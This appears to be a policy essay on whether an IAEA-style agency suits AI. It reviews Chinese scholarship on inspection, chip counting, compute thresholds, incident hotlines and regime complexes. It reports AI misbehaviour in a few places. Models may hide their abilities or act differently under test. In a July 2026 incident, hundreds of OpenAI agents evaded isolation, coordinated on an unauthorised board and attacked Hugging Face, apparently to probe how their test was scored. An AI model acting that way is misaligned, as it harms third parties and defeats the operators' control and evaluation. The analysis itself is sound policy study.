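- Commercial development moves quickly, so an inspector's assessment may soon be out of date.
- A system's behaviour depends on its training data and parameters, and inspectors who have access to both may still not understand them.
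- The system itself may hide its real abilities and intentions.

The first reason is the strongest. A missile silo takes months to build and satellites can photograph it, but an army can install new targeting software in an afternoon and remove it before inspectors arrive. The second reason applies less to hardware than to software, because even a fast-moving company can't replace a whole data centre in a week.

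The fourth, concealment, rests on a doubtful inference. Ding Yi and Jiang derive it from "robustness", which they define as a system's ability to withstand varied conditions and hostile pressure. A drone that keeps flying when an enemy jams its signals is robust, but that doesn't make it deceptive. A better reason to worry is that an army could program a system to behave well during inspections, as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. An AI model might also learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

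They also point out that an inspector may understand a system and still not know what it is for. The same drone can watch a border or attack across it. An AI-assisted missile defence looks defensive, but it may also help a government launch its own missiles on warning, before the incoming ones land. They expect inspection and enforcement to become more complicated, and violations more likely, because commercial suppliers now play a large part in military AI. They cite earlier research suggesting that arms control works better with fewer participants.

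Ding Yi and Jiang conclude that hardware checks alone cannot reveal the state of a country's AI armaments. Instead of relying mainly on inspection, they propose more research on explaining and controlling AI systems, and a shared promise by China and the United States to test their weapons rigorously. English readers could easily misunderstand that promise, because "verification" translates two different Chinese words. Ding Yi and Jiang use 核查 for checking whether another country has kept its word, and 验证 for confirming that a system works as intended. The promise uses 验证, which each army could do by itself without admitting foreigners.

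### Agreeing on what to look for

Inspectors also need a definition of what is forbidden. At talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, governments agreed in 2019 on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain accountable for the use of weapons. Xu Peixi, a professor at the Communication University of China, reports in CGAIG's periodical that the governments did not agree on what to ban, what legal form a ban should take, or how to enforce it.

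Xu also describes the Chinese government's proposal to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, those with at least five features: they are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve. The proposal would be very hard to verify. A weapon appears to need all five features to be banned, so an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. Inspectors would then have to check that the switch worked and that no later update had disabled it.

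A shared vocabulary would help a little. Inspectors would still have to work out where to look, but without agreed terms the two sides might count different things and accuse each other of cheating. In 2021 Zhu Rongsheng suggested that Chinese and American scholars compile a joint glossary of AI terms, as they had for nuclear security. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (roughly, "AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), published in June 2026, CISS says that it and the Brookings Institution have each issued three reports on AI terminology.

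Zhu also recounts an episode relevant to software inspection, although he tells it to criticise American policy. The US Defense Department restricted drones made by the Chinese company DJI on security grounds in 2018. In June 2021, according to Zhu, the Pentagon said that tests had found no malicious code and recommended that government bodies keep using the drones. But the following month it said that a report clearing some DJI models was inaccurate and that the company's products remained a potential threat. The testers had the drones themselves, which is more access than most arms inspectors could expect, but their favourable result did not settle whether the drones were a security threat.

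### Counting chips

The best reply to these objections is that inspectors could track advanced chips much as they track plutonium under nuclear safeguards. Chips are physical objects that can't be sent over the internet, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. Only a handful of companies can make them, in factories that cost billions of dollars and depend on specialised machines from very few suppliers. Developers put the chips in large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, which are visible in satellite images.

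Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because they are separate objects, while the plutonium is dissolved in acid and moving through pipes. Manufacturers could give each chip a serial number that is hard to forge, and an inspector could compare the numbers in a data centre with the owner's records of chips bought, sold and scrapped. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus removals, should equal the closing stock exactly. If a thousand chips were missing from a hundred thousand, the inspector would have a definite discrepancy to investigate, whereas a 1 percent gap in a plutonium balance might be only measurement error.

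Hidden chips also become outdated within several years, whereas a hidden stock of plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years, stays dangerous more or less indefinitely. A new agency would begin with millions of chips already sold and no reliable list of their owners, but the chips it never found would gradually matter less.

Inspectors would also need to find out what the chips are doing, which is harder. A government that holds separated plutonium outside its declared stock has already broken its agreement, but a company with fifty thousand chips may be training a dangerous model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

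Inspectors could get some evidence of a training run from power use and from the connections between chips, since a large run keeps many chips busy together for weeks. They could check more if the developer saved copies of the model at intervals and recorded the data used in between. An inspector would repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of the training on a trusted machine and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. This would show whether the declared run was genuine, but it would not rule out another run on undeclared chips, so the problem of completeness would remain.

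These checks would do little about the weapons that worry Ding Yi and Jiang. Drone software can run on a small chip inside the drone, and an army can train it without a frontier-sized data centre. Their scepticism about hardware checks is therefore compatible with the case for counting chips, which concerns frontier models in civilian hands. An agreement could cover large training runs and leave military software to a separate arrangement, though governments would have to admit that it left out much of what armies do with AI.

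Su and Jia come closest to a direct answer with their point about the computing bottleneck. If a new approach to AI removed that bottleneck, the agency would be wrong to count computing power. Plutonium inspectors don't face this risk, because physics fixes the amount of fissile material a bomb needs within fairly narrow limits, and they have used the 8 kg figure for decades.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

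Even without a new approach, developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a ninth as many in two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A rule that applies only above 10²⁶ operations would not cover it by then.

The table converts this into objects an inspector might see. It assumes a 100-day training run on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100. It also assumes that each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Because chips improve, the figures in the later rows are, if anything, too high.

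| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 14 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.5 megawatts |

At first the developer needs a large data centre that would be difficult to hide. After four years it needs a few hundred chips, which fit in one room of an ordinary building, and inspectors would be unlikely to find them all. This assumes that the number of chips needed for the same run falls to a third each year. A slower fall would give inspectors more time. If the number halved each year, the run would still need about 1,800 chips after four years.

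The agency could lower its threshold every year, but it would then have to inspect more and more companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous. Alternatively, it could inspect only the largest training runs of the day, which would still need enormous clusters because leading developers tend to use as much computation as they can afford. Inspectors would then see each new capability when it first appeared but lose track of it a few years later. That could still be worthwhile if governments used the time to prepare, but it would achieve less than the IAEA, which tracks plutonium for as long as a country has it.

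### Inspecting what a model can do

If computation is a poor guide to capability, inspectors could test the models themselves. Li Yan of CICIR proposes something similar, with red lines for intolerable risks such as a credible path to mass casualties or the paralysis of critical infrastructure. If a model crossed a red line, development and deployment would stop immediately, and "third-party verification" and the strictest controls would follow. Lower yellow lines would apply to models that behave strangely or overstep their limits. Crossing one would lead to a fuller assessment and closer monitoring.

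In this scheme, the third party arrives after someone notices that a model has crossed the line. IAEA inspectors visit on a regular schedule whether or not anyone suspects a breach, so a government can't keep them away by staying silent about one. Li doesn't say who the third party would be, or who would let it into a company's laboratory if the company and its government both denied that anything was wrong.

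Li would partly fill the gap with records and surveillance. Developers would register algorithms, test their models for safety and keep auditable records from research to retirement. A global network would use AI to detect dangers in real time, including systems that escape their operators' control and malicious changes to models. The record-keeping is sensible, and nuclear accountancy also begins with the operator's records. The network is less convincing, because although it might detect a cyberattack or a wave of fake videos, which happen in public, it could hardly detect somebody retraining a downloaded model on a private computer until that person used it.

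### What inspectors might learn

The more inspectors examine, the more secrets they may see. A developer would worry about exposing its model weights, training methods and customers' data. A government whose intelligence agencies or armed forces rent space in the same data centres might also worry about exposing their secrets.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control, beginning with the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington and Moscow differed mainly over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or an underground explosion. The Soviet Union offered two or three, and the United States wanted at least seven. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

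Ding Yi and Jiang warn that AI helps American intelligence locate China's missile bases and nuclear-armed submarines, and they describe better concealment of these forces as part of China's response. They also want more transparency about AI in armaments. They don't discuss what AI inspectors might learn, but the two aims could conflict in practice, because an inspector allowed to see how China uses AI to protect its missiles might learn how to find them.

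Some techniques reduce the conflict. Under the Additional Protocol, a host can cover equipment or restrict access to parts of a site as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. Weapons scientists have designed instruments that show whether a warhead matches a template without displaying the measurements. A comparable device for AI might check that a training run stayed under an agreed limit without revealing the weights. Each side would have to trust the device, so each would want to take it apart beforehand and would not want its chips to come from the other side.

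In August 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. An AI agreement on the same principle would start with what countries can observe from a distance, mainly the size of the largest data centres and the power they use. Without entering a site, countries could use this information to estimate the maximum computation available there, but they could not tell what the machines were computing.

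## Rivalry and crisis: would states cooperate as they did over nuclear weapons

Much of the hope for an agreement on AI rests on the argument that if the United States and the Soviet Union could restrain a dangerous technology while competing over almost everything else, the United States and China can too. Washington and Moscow signed the 1963 test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. Four years later, while American troops were fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam, they submitted identical drafts of the NPT to a disarmament conference in Geneva.

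Su and Jia describe a version of this argument in which Beijing and Washington would learn from how the two Cold War powers worked together to stop nuclear weapons spreading. They cite the 2023 article by Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen and others in connection with it. But the article's abstract reads as a survey of opinion rather than support for the Cold War model. Zhu and colleagues list lessons from arms control as one of several proposals in circulation, alongside a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons and rules to guide the technology's development, and they expect none of these to dominate soon.

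In November 2019, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who was then head of CISS, spoke on a panel with Henry Kissinger at the New Economy Forum in Beijing. She said the United States and the Soviet Union went through many crises, some of which threatened to destroy humanity, before they arrived at any arrangement for restraint and coexistence. She asked whether China and the United States would need a bigger crisis to find the right path.

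Her account of the Cold War is only partly right. The IAEA opened in 1957, talks on a test ban began in 1958, and the UN General Assembly called for a non-proliferation agreement in 1961, all before the Cuban crisis of 1962. The crisis gave leaders a reason to finish some of this work. In 1967 the two powers also agreed not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, although neither had first frightened the other by doing so.

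The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a better example of cooperation prompted by a crisis. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, describes it in a chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic cables usually took several hours to arrive, and the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode an important message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963. They first used it formally during the Six-Day War of 1967, and again in the wars of 1971 and 1973. Dong says it settled no basic dispute but more than once gave leaders a few extra hours before they did something irreversible.

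### The Cold War fallacy

Su and Jia call it a "Cold War fallacy" (冷战误区) to understand Chinese and American competition over AI through the Soviet-American contest. The Cold War powers fought for global supremacy, so one side's gain was mostly the other's loss, and their blocs had almost no economic ties. China and the United States depend heavily on each other for trade, technology and supplies, in a world with several centres of power. Fu had made a similar point about AI itself. Chinese and American researchers together wrote about 4,000 AI papers between 2013 and 2017. American companies led in semiconductors, while China's huge number of users helped developers improve their algorithms quickly.

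If Su and Jia are right about this, the hopeful argument becomes stronger, because two countries that trade with each other and could both gain from a technology should find restraint easier than two for which neither is true. Su and Jia want the countries to cooperate, and they mainly argue against the belief that China is a new Soviet Union. They fear that if people see technology as a race that one side must win, every dispute, from product development to writing international rules, will seem to decide the future world order. A frightened and hostile public might then punish leaders who compromise and push them towards a more aggressive foreign policy.

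But interdependence also gives each country a way to hurt the other. The United States has withheld advanced chips from China, and in 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which many manufacturers need. The Soviet Union had no comparable dependence, because it did not build its missiles with American components. Fu warned that if the United States insisted on separating the two economies, China would have to find other partners or solve its problems alone. Each government therefore has a reason to cooperate while it depends on the other, but also a reason to end that dependence as soon as it can.

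Su and Jia also complain that the comparison leaves out other countries. This is a fair criticism of people who think a deal between Washington and Beijing would be enough, but the NPT was not just a deal between two powers. Ireland promoted the idea for years before the superpowers took it up, and countries without nuclear weapons pressed for the treaty's promises on peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament. Anyone who took the treaty seriously as a model would have to ask what such countries would want in return for accepting limits on AI.

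Su and Jia have a more specific worry about the NPT's unequal terms. They think that talk of nuclear-style rules will remind governments how the treaty restricted latecomers, and that these governments may then hurry to develop AI while the rules are still unsettled. That would waste resources and feed the arms race the rules were meant to prevent. For example, if the leading powers announced that only countries with a frontier model by the end of 2028 could keep building them, every government with ambitions in AI would have a strong reason to produce one before the deadline.

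The NPT avoided this problem, perhaps by accident. Its cutoff of 1 January 1967 had already passed when the superpowers submitted their drafts that August, so no country could rush to meet it. An AI treaty could also use a past date, but its drafters would have to persuade other countries to accept a permanent advantage for the United States, China and perhaps a few others. A government that expected such a treaty might also still try to qualify early.

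### What rivals would agree to prevent

Su and Jia's distinction between information asymmetry and shared ignorance also applies to rivalry. The superpowers could agree on a limit because both understood the danger of more countries getting the bomb. Su and Jia write that technical competition between the nuclear powers did not weaken their motive to prevent proliferation. With AI, nobody knows the dangers in advance, so competition can spread into many fields at once, with no limit that both sides recognise.

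This helps explain why an agreement on AI would be harder to write, but knowing the danger did not make nuclear agreement easy either. Everyone knew after August 1945 what an atomic bomb could do, but the NPT did not open for signature until 1968. During those years the two superpowers disagreed about inspections, Germany and almost everything else. They agreed that other countries should not have the bomb long before they agreed to reduce their own stocks, which together exceeded 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

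Ignorance can help negotiators a little, because a government that doesn't know whether a rule will favour it or its rival has less reason to fight over the wording. But two governments that don't know what to prohibit can agree only on procedures, such as telling each other when something has gone wrong.

Su and Jia draw a different conclusion from their own argument. They say people should learn to live with uncertainty about AI instead of trying, in growing panic, to close every supposed gap in their defences. They cite a remark by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng that in international security uncertainty is normal and certainty is scarce. This is sensible advice for an anxious public, but it is less helpful to an official who has just learned that an unknown AI system is inside the country's power grid and must decide whether a foreign government sent it.

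### Qi Haotian's four relationships

In Qi Haotian's theory of four kinds of relationship between countries, ignorance can vary from one use of AI to another. Qi measures the level of risk only by how bad the consequences could be. He leaves out probability because it would overlap with his other criterion, identifiability, which is the chance of recognising a particular risk.

A coding error, data leak or hardware fault is fairly easy to identify, because engineers can look for it with tests and audits before a system goes into use. Risks that come from long use, changing surroundings or interactions between systems are harder to identify. Qi reasons that people can recognise a danger as a common threat if they can see it clearly, but tend to suspect each other if they can't. The level of risk then determines how strongly they cooperate or distance themselves from each other.

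| | High risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to identify** | Regulation and prevention: AI in nuclear weapons systems; data protection between the EU and Japan | Joint development: digital factories run by Chinese and German partners; AI for farming |
| **Harder to identify** | Competitive confrontation: the race in large language models; cyber attacks and autonomous weapons | Cautious separation: AI's demand for electricity; entertainment |

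Qi puts the nuclear example in the category of regulation and prevention, which he calls "passive cooperation" because the parties only want to avoid a disaster and have no common project. His evidence is that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed, when they met in Lima in November 2024, that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement is one of the few available examples of the two governments cooperating over AI.

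Language models fall into the category of competitive confrontation. Qi writes that DeepSeek's cheap and capable model of early 2025 shook markets and the industry, and made the United States more inclined to compete with China and restrict its technology. President Trump called the model a wake-up call for American companies.

Countries may also disagree about how serious a risk is. According to Qi, China and the EU take data security more seriously than the United States does, so they struggle to agree on common standards with it even though everyone understands what a data leak is. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because it found American protection inadequate. The two sides reached a new arrangement only after the United States strengthened its safeguards. On autonomous weapons, Qi contrasts the American emphasis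 on keeping systems controllable with Russia's interest in the military advantage they offer.

Qi's scheme is more useful than a single verdict on AI because it allows for change. If Chinese and American laboratories developed a test that both governments trusted to show whether a language model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, that one risk would move from the confrontation category to the prevention category. The two governments could then agree to prevent it while their companies went on competing to sell chatbots. A risk could also move the other way if a new ability made a harmless product dangerous.

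Qi chose his cases because they were typical of each box in the table, so they illustrate the theory but can't test it. The race in language models also has a simpler explanation, which is that companies expect to make a great deal of money from them and governments expect to gain military and economic power. Both would probably keep racing even if someone identified every risk, much as the superpowers kept building missiles whose effects they understood very well.

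The nuclear case is also less clear than Qi makes it. He puts AI for military command and decision-making in general among the risks that are hard to identify, but nuclear weapons among the easier ones. People can easily identify the disaster itself, a machine launching a missile, but they can't so easily see how software might contribute to it. Qi acknowledges something like this in his chapter of Xiao and colleagues, where he writes that the hardest problem is not AI "controlling the button" or replacing human decisions. Armed forces are putting AI into many parts of large systems in which people and machines work together. An officer could keep full authority over a launch and still rely on a warning produced by faulty software.

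Two researchers at CISS judge the Lima agreement differently. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, says it drew a clear red line and gave the two countries a solid foundation. Zheng Lefeng, in his chapter of the CISS collection on non-state actors, calls it a mostly symbolic statement of principle, though he values it as a sign that rivals can agree about risks humanity could not bear. Zheng's description seems more accurate, because neither government promised to let the other check anything.

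Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He suggests breaking the systems and possible conflicts into steps and looking for the risks in each. He also expects secrecy, weak trust and the difficulty of verification to prevent much deeper cooperation on nuclear matters for now, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. Qi's theory suggests that states will cooperate most where the danger is grave and obvious, but governments also keep the most secrets on these subjects, so they may find it very hard to go beyond announcing a principle.

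### A common enemy

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated most readily on limits that applied to other countries. The Soviet Union badly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and the United States worried about proliferation more generally. Both therefore wanted the NPT, and neither had to trust the other with its own security to support it.

In his chapter, Zheng gives three reasons why China and the United States might also work together to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Both countries face the same attacks on their networks and the same biological dangers. The subject is fairly technical, so ideology matters less. And cooperation would aim to prevent the most dangerous uses without limiting either country's development of AI. He also notes that the main nuclear powers strongly agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, despite their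 other differences.

The third reason is the weakest. Banning the misuse of AI would burden neither country much, but the measures needed to prevent it might. If the two governments agreed that developers should withhold the weights of certain models, companies such as DeepSeek that publish theirs would lose more than companies that already keep them private. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the Americans had chosen the rule for that reason. The Soviet Union had no such suspicion about keeping the bomb from West Germany, because it did not plan to export nuclear weapons.

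Qi's chapter in the same collection sets three conditions for cooperation that would partly meet this objection:

- The two countries should work on particular dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or help with designing pathogens, and leave aside their political differences.
- They should begin with small, separate steps and add to them as they gain experience. Each might, for example, require its own developers to block certain chemical and biological answers, while regulators and research institutes exchange a limited amount of technical information.
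- Their measures should leave room for legitimate development, including in poorer countries.

Qi calls the small steps "parallel" because each government would act at home and neither would inspect the other. This avoids most of the difficulties of verification but works only if each believes the other is keeping its side of the bargain. Qi hopes that repeated contact will build that belief. He also argues that an AI tool for designing biological agents becomes very dangerous when laboratories are badly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. The two governments could improve laboratory supervision or customs checks without agreeing about AI models.

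### The Hugging Face intrusion

In 2025 Su and Jia observed that nuclear controls resulted partly from the Cuban missile crisis, whereas there had not yet been a great crisis over AI. They used this difference to question why people were comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Their claim that experts had caused the public's fear of AI also depended on the absence of any real disaster.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents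 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

Unlike the Cuban missile crisis, this incident did not bring two governments close to war, and the companies involved were not on opposite sides of a geopolitical conflict. Su and Jia's statement that AI has had no great crisis therefore still holds if "great" means on the scale of 1962. But public worry about runaway AI systems can no longer be attributed only to experts' warnings.

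The intrusion is more informative about how a crisis between governments might begin. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

Suppose the victim had been a Chinese government ministry. Its investigators might have traced the attack to American computers within a day or two. The US government would have truthfully denied ordering it, but would have had no better explanation. Xiao Qian had warned of this kind of misunderstanding in the June report, a month before the intrusion. She wrote that as AI systems become more independent and harder to understand, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack,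 and may increasingly mistake failures for hostile acts.

The Cuban crisis also involved unauthorised acts. On 27 October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and the same day another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Kennedy and Khrushchev each had to guess whether the other had intended what happened. The nuclear comparison is a good one in this respect, even if AI is nothing like a bomb.

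### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks have moved forward without a disaster to prompt them, though not steadily. Chinese and American officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Zheng writes in his chapter that it then stalled without substantial progress, first because of disagreements over technology policy and security, and then because of the change of government in Washington. Sun recounts that after Xi and Trump met in Busan in 2025, both sides promised to continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI. In March 2026 Zheng urged them to restart the dialogue while relations were improving. Xiao and colleagues write that the two leaders agreed to launch a dialogue when they met in Beijing two months later.

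The two governments agreed to talk before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the intrusion can't have been the reason. They did not need a greater crisis to start talking, which slightly supports a hopeful answer to Fu's question. But she had asked what it would take for them to restrain themselves, and an agreement to talk does not commit either government to restraint.

On 25 September, after another meeting between Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Su and Jia would presumably prefer the Chinese name, because they advise against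 letting superintelligence and doomsday scenarios crowd out more immediate problems. The difference need not matter much in practice, but it may mean the two governments do not yet have the same dangers in mind.

An incident channel is well suited to risks that neither side fully understands, because the parties don't have to know in advance what will go wrong. In the June report, Qi had already said that the two sides should use such a channel to establish whether a dangerous event was real, whether somebody had faked it and whether it was spreading. They would not use it to resolve a crisis or settle who was to blame. Each side would quickly report the time of the event, the sector affected, its confidence about the source, any signs of deception it had found and the steps it had taken to contain the damage.

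Dong proposes something similar for faked videos. The two governments would consult for a few hours before either responded publicly, because a convincing fake takes minutes to produce but experts may need days or weeks to expose it. She doubts that teaching the public to recognise fakes would help, and thinks it nearly impossible for a leader to ask an angry public to wait. Leaders would therefore need to agree on the procedure beforehand.

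Leaders using the channel might also find it harder to learn what had happened than leaders using the 1963 hotline did. Kennedy and Khrushchev could ask their own armed forces, even if the answer was sometimes slow or wrong. An American or Chinese leader asked about a strange cyber attack might have to question a private company, which might not know either. If Beijing had called in the week after the July attack, Washington would have answered honestly that it had no idea what had happened. That is better than silence, but a worried government may not believe it. To give a more useful answer, each government would need its own developers to keep good records of what their agents do and to report a loss of control at once, which it could require without waiting for the other government.

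## Three verdicts on an IAEA for AI, and the alternatives proposed

An incident channel depends on each government telling the other what it knows, whereas IAEA safeguards allow for the possibility that a government that signed a treaty is building a bomb anyway. A fair test for any alternative to an IAEA-style agency is therefore how it would deal with a state that cheats. With AI, a state might train a model above an agreed limit in an undeclared data centre, or promise to make its developers test for dangerous capabilities and then let them skip the tests.

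### Which of the agency's jobs the scholars want

The IAEA assesses technical questions, writes safety standards and gives countries technical aid, all of which need only voluntary cooperation. Because some countries don't cooperate, it also carries out inspections and reports breaches to the Security Council. A body for AI could do any of these jobs without the others.

Li Yan, Lu Chuanying, Zheng Lefeng, Qi Haotian and Gui Changni all make proposals about institutions. Gui is a senior engineer at the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body that tests computer products for security flaws. Gui (2024) set out a detailed plan in *人工智能全球治理机制复合体构建探析* (roughly, "Building a regime complex for global AI governance"). In the table, "passes over" means that the author neither proposes nor opposes the idea.

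| Author | Scientific assessment | Standards | Technical aid | Inspection | Referral of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui | Accepts: a UN assessment centre | Accepts: a new AI standards body | Accepts: computing power, hardware, data and training | Passes over: states and companies report on themselves | Passes over |
| Lu | Accepts: joint tests of frontier models | Accepts: minimum standards in a treaty | Accepts: a fund | Partly: safety reviews of open-source models, reviewer unnamed | Calls for a compliance system, without details |
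| Li Yan | Accepts: independent research institutes | Accepts: risk thresholds and red lines | Accepts: computing and data infrastructure | Partly: third-party verification once a model crosses a red line | Passes over |
| Zheng | Accepts: the UN scientific panel | Accepts: a list of red lines | Passes over | Rejects limits on quantities or materials | Passes over |
| Qi | Accepts: early warning and exchange of information | Accepts: similar safeguards in each country | Accepts: help for developing countries | Passes over | Passes over |

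Most of these scholars want assessment, standards and aid, which place little burden on governments. They are much vaguer about inspection, and none says who would hear the case if a state broke the rules.

Gui recommends checks (核查) before companies deploy a system. Gui's example is a US Department of Homeland Security plan for testing AI systems, so these checks would be domestic. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao use the same word for checking whether another country has kept its promises.

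### Workable, partly useful or misconceived

Su and Jia belong under "misconceived". They think a strong nonproliferation system is the wrong remedy for AI, which has to spread to be worth much, and they expect such a system to do harm. They would control some of AI's components, but that doesn't amount to supporting an agency like the IAEA.

Zheng finds the nuclear model partly useful, although he is judging the whole non-proliferation system, not just the IAEA. He doubts that controls on materials would work for AI, but he would keep other parts of the system in some form. He wants the UN to spell out each country's responsibility for preventing misuse, and China and the United States to agree on red lines that other countries could then adopt.

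The other scholars in the table propose different institutions without judging the IAEA as a model. Gui and Lu's proposal for a looser arrangement doesn't make them critics of the model, since they could recommend it because governments might accept it and still think inspectors would be better. Sun Chenghao's proposal for multilateral export controls doesn't show whether he favors an agency either, because suppliers can refuse a sale with or without one.

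None of these authors argues that an agency with all of the IAEA's functions would work for AI. There are only a few of them, and several wrote for the same research centre, so this is weak evidence about Chinese opinion in general. Yan Shaohua and Yang Zhao, who compared European and American regulation, do want China to help build a multilateral mechanism or an international organisation for AI, but they don't say what powers it should have.

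Feng Shuai and Zhang Tianyu of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies report, in a survey of international organisations for CGAIG's periodical, that the UN's advisory body on AI studied a regulator modelled on the IAEA. They neither endorse nor criticise the idea. The advisory body's final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue but no such regulator. It left open the possibility of an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law both sat on the body, but this is poor evidence of what either thinks about an IAEA for AI, because thirty-nine people had to agree on the text.

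### A regime complex

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single authority above them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genetic resources, where agreements on farming, trade, patents and conservation could all apply to the same seed. Lu and the American researcher John Mallery applied the idea to AI in 2018, five years before OpenAI's founders called for an IAEA for AI. Gui cites their description of AI governance as many loosely connected mechanisms.

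Gui doesn't expect a single framework to replace the many international initiatives on AI safety any time soon. Governments are reluctant to give up sovereignty and wary of creating a specialised AI organisation, so they add AI to the agendas of familiar bodies such as the G7 and the G20. Gui would accept that there are many initiatives and organise them.

The plan would divide the work by layer. Companies would bear strict product liability for faults in algorithms and data. They and professional bodies such as the IEEE, an international association of engineers, would write ethical codes. Governments and international organisations would set basic principles and make binding law. Membership could also vary with the problem. Nearly every country might take part in talks on access to AI, but only a few in talks on a narrow security risk. Companies would join where governments needed their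 knowledge.

The UN would act as an "umbrella" (伞) over all this. Gui proposes that it run an assessment centre, to explain scientific advances to policymakers and the public, and a transparency centre. Governments would report their AI regulations to the transparency centre, and companies would report their most advanced civilian research.

Such an arrangement can begin with existing organisations, and if one fails the others can carry on. It may also adapt faster, because a technical committee can revise its own standard, while a treaty that fixed a compute threshold might need every member's consent to change it. Gui cites the researcher Peter Cihon, who has compared the two approaches and lists slowness and fragility among the drawbacks of centralised institutions.

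But Gui's own evidence shows how little loose arrangements can achieve. 193 countries back UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, yet fewer than a quarter of them have worked with UNESCO on tools for carrying it out. Six American technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and it has since lost members, which Gui attributes mainly to its accomplishing too little. Overlapping rules also allow a company or government to take its case to whichever body is likely to be most lenient.

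A state that cheated would have little to fear from the transparency centre, because the centre would have only the information that governments and companies chose to send it. Gui says that binding law would make the consequences of breaking a promise more serious, but not who would impose them. Having several institutions might help a little, because a government could expose its cheating by contradicting itself, for example by telling one body that it has no large training projects and asking another for advice on cooling them. But someone would have to compare the two statements, and Gui doesn't assign that job to anyone.

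Nuclear control is arguably a regime complex too, since no single authority oversees its treaties and agencies. Gui's plan is therefore less of an alternative to the nuclear model than it seems, and closer to that model without its inspection agency.

### Matching the institution to the problem

Xue Lan, the head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, starts from a similar diagnosis. As Gui summarises an interview from March 2024, Xue saw five problems:

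- Rules develop more slowly than the technology.
- Governments know less about AI than companies do.
- The cost of misusing AI is out of proportion to the cost of controlling the risk.
- International efforts overlap and contradict each other.
- Geopolitical rivalry makes agreement harder.

Xue's remedies included more self-regulation by companies, stronger international governance and "agile governance", in which regulators keep revising their rules as the technology changes. But if a rule changes every few months, a dishonest government can more easily claim to have misunderstood it or followed the previous version than it could with a fixed yardstick like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium.

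In 2024 Xue and Zhao Jing also published an analysis of international AI governance that starts from the characteristics of the technology and the attributes of each issue. On this approach, the question of whether AI needs an IAEA is too broad. Inspectors might be useful for large training runs, which require equipment they can find, but useless against deepfakes, which anyone can make at home. If each issue had its own agreement, a state could cheat on one without causing the others to collapse. It would also be easier to see which agreements need inspectors.

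Li Yan cites an article by Xue, Yu Hanzhi and Su's co-author Jia Kai, which describes AI governance as moving from processes shared with companies and civil society towards processes led by governments. If they are right, a treaty may be a little more likely than one would expect from the number of voluntary codes.

### The ozone treaty as a model

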